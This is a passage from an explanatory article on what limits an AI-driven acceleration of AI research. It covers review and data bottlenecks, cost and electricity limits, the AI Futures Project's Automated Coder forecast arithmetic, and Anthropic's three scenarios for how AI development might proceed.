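The dates are not forecasts, because Burtsev chose the feedback strengths to illustrate different outcomes and nobody has measured the potential gain or the share that survives. The paper is more useful for its account of how bottlenecks work, including between companies. If each of two laboratories has an internal reproduction number of 0.7 and gains another 0.4 from the other's work, the combined number is 1.1. Published methods and shared tools could then sustain an acceleration that neither laboratory could sustain alone.

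### Why each relief may expose a harder limit

Faster coding has moved the bottleneck at Anthropic to human review. It has also strained GitHub's capacity, with about a billion commits in all of 2025 and 275 million a week by mid-2026. In computer security, Mythos Preview found more than ten thousand serious software flaws in the first weeks of an Anthropic project, so the main delay is now fixing flaws rather than finding them.

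When AI removes one bottleneck, the next isn't always harder to remove, though the hardest tasks to automate tend to be automated last. For example, if AI automates coding and experiment design, the next bottleneck may be data.

Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* describes how AI can produce some of its own training data. AI can generate many mathematics problems, keep those with answers that check out, and train on them. It can also practise in simulated environments, as the program AlphaZero did to master chess in four hours. These methods work much less well where nobody can check an answer quickly. Progress there may require data from people or from real use, or a new way for AI to learn from far fewer examples.

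Cunningham and colleagues therefore consider a narrow acceleration more likely in the near term than a broad one. AI might rapidly improve at coding, mathematics and making algorithms more efficient, but improve only slowly at messier work. A narrow acceleration could still become broad if a system optimizing only for benchmark scores discovered a much more efficient way to learn.

Money and electricity may also become tighter limits. Garicano and Imas, whose work Noahpinion summarises, find that each unit of AI progress costs more than the last. Their model suggests that ideas in AI research are getting harder to find. Local opposition in the United States led to the cancellation of at least 20 data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. AI can't easily overcome such opposition, though it can make better use of existing chips.

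### When coding might stop being a limit

The AI Futures Project, which published the scenario *AI 2027*, tries to predict when the Automated Coder will arrive. This is an AI so good at coding that the leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for code. The group's August 2026 update, by Eli Lifland, Daniel Kokotajlo and Brendan Halstead, bases its preferred forecast on coding uplift, which is how many times faster engineers work with AI.

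Kokotajlo's median estimates are that uplift is now 2 and that the part above 1 doubles every five months. He expects the Automated Coder milestone to correspond to an uplift of 20, so the part above 1 has to grow from 1 to 19. That takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months, which puts the milestone in May 2028. If the doubling time is 3.5 months, it arrives around November 2027. The group derives the 3.5-month figure from only two surveys of Anthropic staff, and the first covered only some of the heaviest users of Claude Code.

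The group estimates current progress at 15 index points a year, so a doubling time of five months corresponds to 6.25 points. At that rate, the gain in coding speed per point rises from about 5.5 per cent today towards 11 per cent, staying below the 15 per cent threshold. With a doubling time of 3.5 months, it rises towards 16 per cent. A difference of six weeks in the doubling time could therefore determine whether the loop becomes self-sustaining. Even this comparison overstates AI's effect on research, because a given percentage gain in coding speed raises research productivity by a smaller percentage.

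The group expects uplift to grow faster than its simple formula predicts as AI gets close to doing every coding task. A reader objected that speeding up human coders, by however much, doesn't show that AI could work without them. Engineers who are 20 times as fast with AI might still be doing something essential.

The forecasters also allow for other bottlenecks. They recently added the time it takes to retrain AI with each new method to their full model, which makes very fast accelerations less likely. Lifland thinks a shortage of data would probably lengthen the forecast. Halstead assumes a 25 per cent chance that unforeseen steps would make the period from the Automated Coder to AI that outperforms top experts last at least six months. He also lowers the model's 70 per cent chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 to 60 per cent. All these forecasts assume that companies and governments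 don't deliberately slow AI down.

### Anthropic's three scenarios

In the first of Anthropic's June 2026 scenarios, the trend stalls, for example because AI never acquires good research judgement or because chip factories and power grids don't expand fast enough. Anthropic thinks this is unlikely, because all the abilities it can measure are still improving.

In the second, AI does most of the work of AI development while people still choose the directions and judge the results. Companies of 100 people could do the work of 10,000 or even 100,000, though the slowest remaining steps would still limit them. Anthropic believes its evidence suggests that AI development is heading this way. People would have to spend very little time on each piece of work, because by Amdahl's law a hundredfold gain is possible only if the steps that don't speed up take less than 1 per cent of the original time.

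In the third scenario, AI designs and builds its own successors, and computing power alone determines how fast AI develops. People mostly oversee and verify what AI systems do. Many limits outside AI research would still remain. Researchers would have to wait decades to learn the effects of taking a drug for decades, and a country would hold its elections on the dates in its constitution.
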